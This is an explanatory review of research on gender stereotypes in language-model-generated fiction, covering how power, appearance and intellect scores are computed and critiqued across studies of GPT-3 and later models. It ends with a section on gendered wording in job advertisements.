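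GPT-3's stories continued or expanded on a family prompt more if the main character was a woman, and stayed with a politics prompt more if the main character was a man. A story that starts with a woman at a cabinet meeting is therefore more likely to drift away from government than one that starts with a man there. Putting a character in an unstereotypical setting reduces this bias less than one might hope, at least when the setting gets only one sentence.

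### Turning descriptions into a power score

Topics describe a whole story, including its other characters. To study only the main characters, the researchers used a parser to find the verbs whose subject was the character and the adjectives that described the character. They left out the prompt, so its wording could not directly affect the scores.

They measured similarity between words rather than counting how many of these words were on a list. Common words such as "want" would have dominated the count, and the count would have left out related words that weren't on the list.

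The program word2vec gives each word a single embedding, a vector of 100 numbers, based on the words that occur around it, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers measured a word's association with appearance as its average similarity to 201 words about beauty and sexuality. They measured its association with intellect in the same way, using 98 words from lists related to the word "intellectual".

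Power needs a different calculation, because words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. People write "a strong heart" and "a weak heart", so "strong" and "weak" occur in much the same surroundings, and a word that is close to one tends to be close to the other. Lucy and Bamman avoided this problem with a method from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*. It subtracts one side from the other before comparing anything:

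power of a word = cos(word, average of the strong words − average of the weak words)

The strong side had 113 words and the weak side had 141. The subtraction cancels what the two sides have in common and leaves an axis that runs from weak to strong.

Here is the calculation with invented vectors of only two numbers. Let the strong words average (0.8, 0.2) and the weak words (0.2, 0.6).

1. The axis is (0.8, 0.2) − (0.2, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.4). Its length is the square root of 0.6² + 0.4², or about 0.72.
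2. Let "commanded" be (0.9, 0.1), with a length of about 0.91. Multiplying it by the axis number by number and adding the results gives 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50. Dividing by both lengths gives a score of about 0.77.
3. Let "trembled" be (0.1, 0.7), with a length of about 0.71. The same steps give 0.06 − 0.28 = −0.22, and then a score of about −0.43.

If we had compared "trembled" with the strong words alone, its similarity would have been 0.38, as though it were a mildly powerful word. The subtraction makes its score negative.

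Finally, the researchers rescaled the scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged them over all the words attached to characters of each gender. Because the results are relative, a negative average means only that the words are weaker than usual for this collection.

### Appearance, intellect and power

Feminine characters had the highest scores for appearance, and masculine characters had the highest scores for power. Both differences appeared in the book excerpts, the full set of GPT-3 stories and the matched stories. GPT-3's characters scored lower on power and intellect than the novelists' characters, but the gaps between feminine and masculine characters were similar.

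Feminine characters generally scored highest on intellect in the books and in the full set of stories, contrary to the stereotype. In the matched stories, the difference between feminine and masculine characters was not significant. Lucy and Bamman suggest that intellect may depend more on a story's other content than on gender. That seems reasonable, because the gaps in appearance and power were still significant in the matched stories, so the sample was large enough to detect differences of that size, though it could have missed a smaller one.

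The word lists for appearance and power come from an earlier study of amateur fiction, which makes the appearance result more convincing. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) analyzed 1.8 billion words from Wattpad, a website where people share stories. Online workers rated how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives related to stereotypes such as "strong", "submissive" or "beautiful". A word went on a list if at least two of its three raters found it related.

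On Wattpad, words from the "beautiful" and "sexual" lists were slightly more common for men than for women, partly because writers often called their heroes "hot" or "dreamy". The lists therefore don't obviously favor women, but women still scored higher on appearance in GPT-3's stories. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the Wattpad study counted words from the lists, while the GPT-3 study measured similarity to them.

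Lucy and Bamman conclude from the matched stories that GPT-3 has "internally linked" gender to appearance and power. The stories show that GPT-3's output associates gender with both, but can't show how the model produces the association. Muthukumarana and colleagues examined the internals of a small newer model and could identify whether a story was for a girl or a boy, but swapping that information changed the wording no more reliably than random changes did.

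### Steering with verbs in the prompt

Lucy and Bamman next asked whether certain verbs in a prompt could produce smarter or more powerful characters. They compared stories from all their prompts with stories from two smaller groups. In one group, the prompt made the character the subject of a verb of thinking, such as "interpret" or "critique", taken from Bloom's Taxonomy, which teachers use to describe levels of learning. In the other, the character was the subject of a high-power verb from the film researchers' lexicon.

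Characters had higher intellect scores when the prompt contained a verb of thinking. The scores excluded the prompt itself, so the verbs must have influenced the text GPT-3 generated. High-power verbs did not produce a similar rise in power. Even when the prompt contained a high-power verb, non-masculine characters (including those whose gender was unclear) still had less power on average than masculine characters overall.

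The researchers infer that traditional power differences may be hard to override and that doing so may require more targeted prompts. They add that they don't want to shift responsibility for preventing harm from developers to users.

A more mundane explanation for the failure is that the high-power verbs were ordinary. Most verbs in the power lexicon give power to the agent, so a sentence with one of them may be much like any other sentence about someone doing something to someone else. "Critique" and "interpret" are rarer, and they suggest a particular kind of person and setting. If the high-power prompts barely differed from the rest, we should expect little change in the stories, whether GPT-3's stereotypes were strong or weak.

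The researchers also selected existing sentences instead of rewriting them. A sentence in which someone critiques something may come from a novel about academics and mention a lecture or a book, and those details could raise the intellect scores even if the verb had no effect. A better test would change only the verb, for example from "Clara asked the captain" to "Clara commanded the captain", and generate stories from both versions. Until someone does this, the results show which kinds of prompt go with which kinds of story, but they are only weak evidence of the verb's effect.

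The test also used two ideas of power. The lexicon used to select the prompts records whether a verb gives its agent more power than its theme. The score used to evaluate the stories measures how close the words describing a character are to "strong" ones. A queen who politely dismisses a minister exercises power in the first sense, but "dismiss" need not be close to any word about strength. GPT-3 could therefore have continued such a prompt with a character who had plenty of authority but received an ordinary score.

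### How well the power score works

The same mismatch affects the main result. The strong side combines lists for "strong" and "dominant", with words such as "smash", "intimidating" and "command". The weak side combines lists for "weak", "dependent", "submissive" and "afraid", with words such as "tired", "sick", "shy" and "shiver". A general described as tired therefore scores lower, even though tiredness is unrelated to authority. The score also leaves out what other people do to a character. If Daniel traps Clara, "trap" counts toward Daniel's score but doesn't change Clara's. The finding that women had less power means that the words describing them were closer to weakness, fear and dependence than the words describing men.

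The finding still matters because it fits a familiar stereotype of women who tremble and men who command. But it isn't evidence that GPT-3 gives women verbs with less power in the film study's sense. To test that, researchers would have to apply the connotation lexicon to the stories.

#### Vectors learned from the same stories

The researchers built the word vectors from the same generated stories and book excerpts they wanted to judge. This helps the vectors reflect what words mean in fiction, where "cold" may describe a person more often than the weather, but it also makes the measurement partly circular.

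Suppose that women in these texts are often afraid and also often hum. "Hum" and "afraid" would then both occur near "she" and "her", so their vectors would become more similar, and "hum" would move toward the weak side. Humming would lower women's power scores, even though it isn't a sign of weakness, because the axis from weak to strong would also run partly from feminine to masculine.

This is a realistic worry, because the lists are gendered. On Wattpad, words from the "strong" list were 2.02 times as common for men, and words from the "weak" list were 1.73 times as common for women. Words from the other three lists on the weak side were also more common for women, by ratios of 1.43 to 1.66. If GPT-3's stories and the novels share even part of that pattern, the axis will reflect some of it.

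Vectors trained on other texts wouldn't solve the problem, because those texts have gender stereotypes too. A more promising approach would be to copy the stories, swap "he" and "she" in a random half of the passages, train the vectors on that copy, and score the original stories. "Hum" would no longer occur near "she" more often than near "he". Any power gap that remained would be harder to attribute to pronouns in the training text. The gap would probably shrink, but nobody knows by how much.

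#### What tests of similar scores have found

Lucy and Bamman do not report comparing their power scores with human readers' judgments. Other studies have tested scores of the same kind, with mixed results.

An and colleagues tested their method only on sentiment, meaning whether words are positive or negative, and argued that the result should extend to other axes. With ten carefully chosen words on each side, the method ranked a random positive word above a random negative one about 92% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy dropped to 67% with "happy" and "evil" as the only two words. With the highest-rated and lowest-rated words from two existing sentiment lexicons, it was 78% for one and 68% for the other. The lexicon results are a little worrying because Lucy and Bamman also relied on existing lists, though theirs were made from fiction and had more than a hundred words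 on each side.

Antoniak and Mimno give another reason to check the lists. They took six sets of words for women from earlier studies and measured how close each one was to a set of unpleasant words. The six results were similar in vectors from reviews of romance novels but varied widely in vectors from reviews of history books and biographies. They also warn that lists from online workers can build popular stereotypes into the measurement. It would be easy to recalculate the power gap without the "afraid" list, or with random halves of each side, to see whether it remains.

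Lucy and Bamman later examined such axes with Tadimeti in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022). They built 723 axes from adjectives with opposite meanings. For each axis, they left out one adjective at a time and checked whether the left-out adjectives fell, on average, on the side they came from. With ordinary word vectors, only 503 axes passed.

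Passing that test doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. In the same study, health occupations came out close to "unhealthy", because doctors work with sick people. Lucy and colleagues point out that a word can be close to a trait for many reasons besides describing someone who has it. The power score may have this problem with verbs about caring. A woman who soothes frightened children would get the verb "soothe", which probably occurs near "frightened" and "shiver", so she could score as weak for calming them.

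Joseph and Morgan (2020) came closest to a direct test of power in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*. They asked people to rate 57 kinds of people, such as judges, toddlers and bullies, on scales that included "powerless" to "powerful", and compared the ratings with scores from word vectors. The average correlation across all their surveys, scales and methods was only 0.32. The scores matched the ratings better on the power scale than on the inactive-to-active scale, which is closer to agency. They were almost always right about extreme cases but much less reliable about ordinary ones.

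If the pattern for kinds of people also holds for verbs, the scores for "commanded" and "trembled" are probably right, while those for "walked" and "looked" are mostly noise. As with the verb labels, random errors alone wouldn't create a gap between women and men, but errors that affect one gender more could, as in the humming and soothing examples.

Human ratings could help reduce such errors. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) combined lists of opposite words with people's ratings of where other words belong on a scale. This made the axes for properties such as size, danger and formality much more accurate, especially where the word lists alone had worked badly. Researchers could do the same for power by asking people to rate a few hundred of the verbs and adjectives from GPT-3's stories, without telling them whether each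 word had described a woman or a man.

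## Other measures of gender in generated stories

Lucy and Bamman judged GPT-3's characters by the verbs and adjectives attached to them. Other researchers have studied what readers might infer about a character, which gender a model gives its characters, who is in charge, and whether a story changes with its audience. They mostly agree that models describe women and men in stereotyped ways, but they disagree about which gender appears more often, largely because they asked for different kinds of story.

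### How the story portrays its main character

Readers infer much about a character that the verbs and adjectives don't state. In "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend", the only verb is "made", but many readers would think that Tina is friendly. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman et al., 2021) collected such inferences using COMeT, a language model that takes an event and generates short phrases about the people involved. For Tina's sentence, these include "friendly" for her character, "to feed" for her motive and "grateful" for her boyfriend's reaction.

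The stories came from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 98,000 very short stories and used it to generate 9,796 more, averaging 37 tokens each, from titles. They treated the character with the most mentions as the protagonist and inferred the protagonist's gender from the pronouns. They replaced names and other mentions of characters with placeholders such as "Protagonist" and "CharacterA" so that the text given to COMeT did not directly reveal anyone's gender.

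COMeT's descriptions of men were closer to words about intellect, and those of women to words about appearance. Both differences also appeared in human-written stories with the same titles, but the appearance gap was wider in GPT-2's stories. Women's inferred motives were more often connected with family, the body or sex, and men's with money, power, leisure, risk or death. In the human stories, risk and death were not linked to gender.

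The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from COMeT's phrases alone, and it was right 68.15% of the time. That result is more impressive if the test set had equal numbers of women and men, because always guessing "man" would then be right only 50% of the time. Men were the protagonists in 64% of the GPT-2 stories with a clear gender, so with that mix, the same guess would be right 64% of the time.

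The accuracy of a second, simpler classifier is some evidence that the numbers were equal. It used only the words of single anonymized sentences and was right 57% of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right about 64% of the time on the lopsided mix. The researchers ran this check to see whether the placeholders had removed the obvious clues to gender, and 57% suggests that they mostly had. The result doesn't rule out stereotypes in COMeT itself, which may have learned from its training data to describe anyone who puts on makeup as pretty.

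#### Power and agency in stories about brilliant people

None of this tests whether GPT-3 gives women less power in the film researchers' sense, because that requires their verb lexicon. *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) applied that lexicon to stories about very intelligent people. The original GPT-3 generated 3,200 stories and an InstructGPT model generated another 3,200, half about women and half about men. Every prompt called the character brilliant, a genius, super smart or a brainiac.

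In both models, men scored higher than women on power and agency, even though the prompts gave both the same talents. This result uses a different measure from Lucy and Bamman's and supports their finding on power, at least for this type of story.

The individual words are less consistent. Six of the 15 words that InstructGPT linked most strongly to men were about making things, such as "invented" and "tinkering", while the highest-ranked such word for women, "invents", was 21st. "Decided" ranked fourth for men and 382nd for women. But the original GPT-3 linked "decided" slightly more to women than to men, and InstructGPT also linked "outsmarted" to women.

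The study can't establish whether instruction training increased or reduced the bias, because the two models had different prompts. The original GPT-3 continued sentences such as "Chloe is super smart", while InstructGPT followed requests such as "Write a story about a woman who is a genius". The InstructGPT prompts draw more attention to gender, which could widen the differences by itself.

#### Valence, arousal and dominance

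Psychologists often describe the emotional meaning of words on three scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, arousal from calm or passive to excited or active, and dominance from weak to in control. A widely used lexicon gives about 20,000 English words a rating from 0 to 1 on each scale, based on people's judgments. Dominance resembles power, but a word's dominance rating doesn't depend on who does what to whom.

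*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) used these scales to compare stories by GPT-3.5 with stories by people. About 97,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where users suggest a premise and others write the story. The forum's users had written 272,600 stories, and GPT-3.5 wrote 206,226 more from the same prompts. The researchers again collected COMeT's phrases about each protagonist and added scores for power, appearance and intellect like those in the GPT-3 study.

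This table gives the average for women minus the average for men, calculated from the published scores. The unit is one standard deviation across all the stories.

| Scale | Stories by people | Stories by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

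GPT-3.5 reproduced every human difference and widened it, though some only slightly. All of the differences are small. The largest is in appearance. If we picked one GPT-3.5 story about a woman and one about a man at random, the story about the woman would have the higher appearance score about 57% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

Scores depended more on whether GPT-3.5 or a human wrote the story than on the character's gender. Women in GPT-3.5's stories averaged 0.24 on power, while men in the human stories averaged −0.38. GPT-3.5 wrote both women and men as cheerful and capable, so it would look better than the human writers if we judged it only by how strong its female characters sound. Its bias appears only when we compare its women with its own men.

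The women in GPT-3.5's stories were more positive than the men but less in control. In the brilliance stories, women also scored higher on sentiment and lower on dominance, but men scored higher on valence. The two measures of positivity gave different results because sentiment came from verbs and valence from adjectives such as "successful" and "brilliant".

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz also tested their scoring on rated words they had held back. For dominance, ranking words along a weak-to-strong axis gave a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, far better than the average of 0.32 that Joseph and Morgan found for similar scores. The difference is probably due in part to the thousands of rated words at each end of this axis. Averaging a word's similarity to strong words gave a correlation of only 0.34. The dominance result is therefore fairly trustworthy, at least for individual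 words, but the appearance and intellect results are less so because they rely on the averaging method.

#### A comparison that favors the models

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), a small study, found stories by GPT-3.5 and especially GPT-4 more progressive about gender roles and sexuality than stories by online workers. The prompt described a human who creates an artificial human, with whom the creator or someone else falls in love. In older versions of this plot, which goes back to the myth of Pygmalion, the creation is nearly always a beautiful woman. The workers wrote 250 stories in 2019, and the models wrote 80 in March 2023.

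Eighty stories with one plot are too few to support a general conclusion. But the result is compatible with the others, because a model can give a woman an unconventional role and still describe her in weaker words than it would use for a man.

### Which gender the model chooses

If the prompt doesn't specify a character's gender, the model either assigns one or leaves it unstated. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for "a story about a day in the life of" people in 66 occupations. People in an earlier study had rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, and half leaned toward women and half toward men. Nearly all the stories had a single main character, so Spillner could identify the character's gender by counting "she" and "he". A check of 90 stories by hand found no mistakes.

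With 27 stories per occupation, 1,171 main characters were women and 609 were men, so women made up 66%. Almost all of the occupations that people associate with women had only female main characters. Those that people associate with men split into three groups:

- Bartenders, butchers, carpenters and computer programmers stayed mostly male.
- Bankers, chefs, pilots and professors were close to evenly divided.
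- Astronauts, lawyers, research scientists and doctors became mostly female, and 97% of the doctors were women.

Female characters replaced male ones in many prestigious jobs, but the reverse did not happen in any of the jobs that people associate with women. Spillner suspects that human feedback during training overcorrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor, but acknowledges that the training texts could also be responsible.

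GPT-3.5 does not always write more women than men. When the Reddit prompts were in the first or second person and GPT-3.5 switched to the third, it chose male protagonists more often than female ones. Both studies used versions of the same model, so the kind of request probably explains much of the difference.

Men also dominate when the prompt mentions neither a job nor a gender. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 children's stories from two OpenAI models and three DeepSeek models. For each story, they counted names and other words from a list of 14,255 gendered terms and subtracted the feminine share from the masculine share. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, four of the models averaged gaps of 0.39 to 0.47, so 69% to 73% of the gendered words were masculine. The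 two shares were nearly equal for the smallest model.

The researchers also had the models include personality traits that psychologists link to gender stereotypes, such as being caring or assertive. GPT-4o's gap, which started at 0.43, rose by 0.10 when the prompt included one trait linked to men and fell by 0.21 when it included one linked to women. Even with the trait linked to women, about 61% of the gendered words were masculine.

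This measure can't identify which character has the trait. If the prompt asks for aggressiveness and the story is about a girl frightened by an aggressive boy, frequent mentions of the girl will push the score toward women. A higher masculine share in stories about aggression therefore doesn't prove that the aggressors are male.

#### When the character is an animal

Talking animals are a useful test because a writer can leave their gender open without awkwardness. *Neutrality Bites* had six models finish a story of up to three sentences in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. With seven animals and four destinations, this produced 23,800 stories. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of them and feminine in 2.2%. In the remaining 57.2%, the model used "it" or repeated the animal's name.

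The models varied widely in how often they made animals masculine. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine and 1.8% feminine. OLMo3 made only 11.5% masculine, but it mostly avoided gender, so its share of feminine animals was only slightly higher, at 3.2%. More than half of all the feminine animals were cats, while only eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a feminine bear.

People also leaned masculine, but less strongly than the models. In a survey, 1,327 readers of a data journalism site made 39.8% of their animals masculine and 13.4% feminine. The paper concludes that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, but the readers saw only the prompt in which the animal goes to a river. On that prompt, 31.6% of the models' animals were masculine and 2.8% were feminine, so the ratio is closer to five. The models also wrote fewer masculine animals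 than the readers did, so the difference in leaning is clearer among animals with a gender, of which 92% were masculine for the models and 75% for the readers.

The researchers argue that neutral wording can hide a bias instead of removing it, and their results support this. OLMo3 avoids gender most often, but its stories still have more than three masculine animals for each feminine one. The researchers also suspect that developers trained the models to be neutral. This is less certain, since they chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them, and English speakers often call animals "it" anyway.

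### Why more women doesn't mean fewer stereotypes

The occupation results don't contradict each other, because the number of women in a model's stories doesn't measure stereotyping. Suppose that women are 90% of the nurses, 40% of the doctors and 10% of the carpenters in one model's stories, and 100%, 97% and 15% in another's. The second model has a higher average share of women, 71% rather than 47%, but it also divides nurses and carpenters more sharply by gender, with a gap of 85 percentage points rather than 80.

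Spillner's stories roughly followed this pattern, and Chen and colleagues found a similar one in their ten models. To detect it, researchers have to report the share for each occupation, because the overall share also depends on which occupations they chose. A list with more building trades, for example, would have produced more male characters.

The number of female main characters can also change without changing how a model portrays women. If a model describes women's looks more often than men's, doubling the number of heroines will double the number of those descriptions. A count of main characters also leaves out everyone else in the story, including the people who take orders or need rescuing.

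### Who holds power over whom

The most direct way to study power is to put a powerful character and a less powerful one in the prompt and see which gender the model gives each. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) did this in a study of 500,000 short texts by five models: two versions of ChatGPT, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Its 50 scenarios came from school, work and personal relationships. Each had a neutral prompt and a prompt with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, or a doctor who treats a patient.

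They fine-tuned a model to find each character's name and gendered words, and at least 97% of its answers were correct on a test set. (It also found at least 97% of what was there.) For each group of people, they then calculated a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = P(group given subordinate role) / P(group given dominant role)

If White women make up 10% of the struggling students and 40% of the star students, their ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A ratio below 1 means the group is more common in the dominant role. The method needs no verb lexicon because the prompt determines which role has more power.

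Women were generally dominant at school and subordinate at work. In the school stories, White women's median ratio across the five models was 0.25, meaning they were four times as common among the stars as among the strugglers. At work, White men had the advantage, with a median of 0.69. The neutral prompts would not have revealed this pattern, because they produced a share of women only slightly higher than that in the US population.

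The researchers estimated race from first names, using voter records in which people had stated their own race. The results differed so much between women of different races that a single figure for women would be misleading. The table combines the stories from all five models for four common names.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
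| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 |

In stories set at school, Sarah and John were each almost twice as likely to be the star student as the struggling one, while Maria was the struggling student 37 times as often as the star. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. In stories set at work, John was dominant more than three times as often as he was subordinate, while Sarah was dominant only slightly more often than she was subordinate.

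The wording of the prompts may have exaggerated the racial gap. The phrase "an American star student who mentors a struggling student" describes only the stronger character as American, so a model could reasonably infer that the other student comes from abroad. The published examples about doctors and social workers have the same structure. This can't easily explain the gender results, however, since the word "American" doesn't imply either gender.

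Very high ratios are also imprecise when the smaller count is close to zero. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The direction of the bias is clear, but one more star student named Juan would have halved the ratio.

Most of the dominant characters in the examples are also kind. They help the subordinate characters by teaching them, healing them or paying the bill. The study therefore shows who gives help and who needs it. The results could differ in stories about bosses who threaten their employees or officers who command soldiers.

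### Whether the story changes with the child it is for

Muthukumarana and colleagues tested whether telling a model that a bedtime story is for a daughter or a son changes the story when the prompt says nothing about the characters. Their prompt specified the storyteller, the family's country of origin and the child's gender. They combined 12 storytellers with 35 countries, asked 16 models for five stories per combination, and compared the stories for daughters and sons within each combination.

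The film researchers' list contains only verbs, while this study's agency and communion dictionaries include other parts of speech too. Agentic words, which relate to achieving and deciding, were more frequent in stories for sons (34.9 per 1,000 tokens) than in stories for daughters (32.1). With stories of 150 words, that is about one extra agentic word in every two or three stories. A parent would be unlikely to notice this difference, which matters only as a pattern over many stories.

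Narrower categories differed more. After adjustment for the storyteller, country and model, words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common for sons, words for ability were 13.0% more common, and words for sociability were 14.4% less common. Words about careers were more than twice as common for sons, but this figure is unreliable because the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

When the researchers pooled the other conditions, stories for sons had more agentic and fewer communal words with every storyteller and every country. GPT-4.1 used almost the same number of agentic words for sons and daughters but fewer communal words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agentic words for sons and about the same number of communal words. A single score for the balance between agentic and communal words would make these models look alike, although they might need different remedies.

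The words come from the whole story, and a story for a son may have a male hero. The researchers did not separate the effect of the child's gender from the effect of the hero's gender. If the models tend to give the hero the child's gender, part of the difference could be the familiar one between male and female characters.

#### Word counts against human judgment

Three people also read 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which story had more of each quality. They agreed well on agency, communion, ability and family, with alphas of 0.76 to 0.80. The workers who labeled single verbs for the film study agreed much less on agency, with an alpha of 0.27. The tasks were different, but people may find agency easier to judge in a story than in an isolated verb.

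The word counts matched the readers' judgments much less well. Here are the rank correlations between the two:

| Quality | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. Half of the study's main finding depends on the count of agentic words, but that count did little to predict which of two stories readers would find more agentic. "Brave" counts as much in "she wished she were brave" as in "she was brave", and a character can take charge of events without any word from the dictionary.

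The average difference may still be meaningful, because chance affects an average over the whole collection much less than it affects a single pair of short stories. But the researchers sensibly conclude that they measured differences in language and did not directly measure what characters do. The test used only 50 pairs and three readers of similar age and background, so it should be repeated.

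A language model was not a good substitute for the readers. The researchers gave the same pairs and criteria to a model they call GPT Astra-6. Its agreement with the readers was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Which GPT-3 findings hold in later models

The best-supported GPT-3 findings are that stories describe women more by their appearance and with less powerful words than men. Both patterns recurred in GPT-3.5, in stories from entirely different prompts. The power gap also appeared in InstructGPT with the verb lexicon, so it doesn't depend on one scoring method. The evidence for more recent models is less direct, because the large 2026 study of bedtime stories varied the listener's gender and did not score individual characters. That study still suggests that the association between boys and agentic language has persisted across several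 generations of models.

Newer models often write about women when the prompt names an occupation, the case researchers and journalists have discussed most. This reverses the earlier surplus of male characters, but the surplus remained in children's stories by GPT-4o and in animal stories by GPT-5.1, so the reversal does not extend to every kind of story.

The results on intellect can't be compared because the studies measured it differently. Lucy and Bamman found no significant gap in GPT-3's matched stories, while men scored slightly higher in GPT-3.5's. The GPT-3 study used the words in the stories and vectors trained on those stories. The GPT-3.5 study used COMeT's inferences and vectors trained on other texts. When Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz repeated their own analysis with the words in the story, some comparisons on appearance and intellect changed, but women still scored higher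 on appearance. The change of method could therefore account for the new gap in intellect.

None of these studies repeated the topic analysis either, so it is unknown whether newer models still give women more family scenes and men more politics and war. The motives in GPT-2's stories show a similar pattern for family, as do the bedtime stories, where family words were 3.7% less common for sons. To test this properly, researchers would need to give a current model Lucy and Bamman's original prompts and score the results by their method.

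## Gendered wording in job ads and who applies

The argument that biased job ads can keep women out of jobs depends on wording affecting who applies. Many employers avoid gender-coded words, which people associate with a gender even though the words don't mention one. They avoid "competitive", for example, because they think it deters women. If such words don't deter women, counting them measures a stereotype in the ad but reveals little about hiring.

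The belief that gendered wording in job ads affects who applies draws heavily on *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). Its experiments showed that wording can make a job sound less appealing to women. Later studies of job seekers' actual behavior have mostly found much smaller effects, or none.

### The word lists

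Gaucher and colleagues combined published lists of agentic and communal words with lists of traits that people associate with men or women. The combined list has 42 masculine entries, such as "ambitio\*", "decisive" and "lead\*", and 40 feminine ones, such as "support\*", "loyal\*" and "understand\*". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "compet\*" covers "compete" and "competitive". An ad's masculine score is the percentage of its words that match the masculine list, and its feminine score is calculated the same way. For example, a 200-word ad with three masculine words has a masculine score of 1.5%.

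Here are two versions of an invented sentence:

| Sentence | Words on the lists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You will lead a team of four, analyze sales data and make decisions about pricing. | lead, analyze, decisions | 20% masculine |
| You will support a team of four, understand sales data and take responsibility for pricing. | support, understand, responsibility | 20% feminine |

The second version changes the score, but it also changes the job from leading a team to supporting one. "You will run a team of four, study sales data and set prices" keeps the authority of the first version without using words from either list. A change in the score therefore doesn't show whether the job has changed too.

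The lists also match words that have little to do with stereotypes. "Respon\*" matches the heading "Responsibilities", "analy\*" matches the job title "analyst", and "compet\*" matches "competent". The lists are still widely known outside psychology. A University of Oregon guide describes an online tool that checks job ads mainly by counting masculine and feminine words from the lists.

### Masculine words in real ads

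The researchers first scored 493 ads from two large Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the words in ads for mostly male occupations, such as plumber and programmer, and 0.70% in ads for mostly female ones, such as nurse and bookkeeper, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. In a second sample of 3,640 ads for student work placements, the figures were 1.12% for subjects with mostly male students and 0.91% for other subjects, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations.

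These differences are statistically significant but small. In the first sample, ads for male-dominated jobs had about one more masculine word per 370 words. The frequency of feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample, even though the feminine list includes "child\*" and early childhood educators were one of the five female-dominated occupations.

Gaucher and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that masculine wording helps to keep women out of male-dominated jobs and doesn't simply reflect who does them. The absence of a difference is weak evidence for that. Some of the masculine words may also just describe the work, such as "analyze" in ads for engineers and programmers.

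### How appealing the jobs seemed

To test whether wording has an effect, the researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of ads for six jobs, including engineer, nurse and real estate agent. In a first experiment, 43 students estimated the share of women in each job. Their estimates were about six percentage points lower for the masculine versions, whether men or women usually held the job.

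Other students then rated the jobs' appeal from 1 to 7. In two of the samples, each student saw all six ads, three in each style. In the other, each woman saw only one ad, for a real estate agent.

| Participants | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
|---|---|---|
| 63 women, six ads | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 33 men, six ads | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| 118 women, one ad | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| 36 women, six ads | 3.89 | 4.31 |

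Women preferred the feminine wording in all three samples. In the one-ad experiment, the gap was about 0.42 standard deviations. If we picked one woman from each group at random, the one who read the feminine ad would give the higher rating about 62% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

Gaucher and colleagues conclude that wording matters mainly to women, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the first sample, the gap was slightly larger for men (0.39) than for women (0.34), though with only 33 men it fell just short of significance. A later sample of 37 men showed no significant preference, so the effect on men remains uncertain.

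#### Belonging or skill

The one-ad experiment tested whether women might avoid a masculine-worded ad because they doubt they could do the job or because they expect not to fit in. Women expected to belong less after reading the masculine version (3.71 versus 4.09), but rated their own skill for the job almost the same (4.89 versus 4.99). In a statistical model, the drop in expected belonging accounted for about three-fifths of the drop in appeal.

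The result on skill counts against the idea that masculine words make women doubt their ability. The result on belonging is less conclusive because the researchers randomly assigned the wording but not the feeling of belonging, and participants rated belonging and appeal in the same questionnaire. A woman may agree that she would fit in at a company because she likes the sound of it.

A simpler explanation is that the two versions described somewhat different workplaces. The feminine engineering ad asked for someone who collaborates well in a team, while the masculine one asked for someone who could perform individually in a competitive environment. The real estate firm promised to "nurture and develop your sales talents" in one version and invited readers to "take our sales challenge" in the other. A woman who prefers training to a challenge is responding to what the firm offers, not only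 to a signal about gender. A separate group judged that both versions required the same skill and training, but that doesn't rule out differences in working conditions.

#### Much stronger wording than in real ads

The masculine test ads averaged 8.4% masculine words and had no feminine ones. Real ads had about 1% or less of each, although a few reached 8%. The difference in masculine words between the two test versions was about 30 times the difference between real ads for men's and women's jobs.

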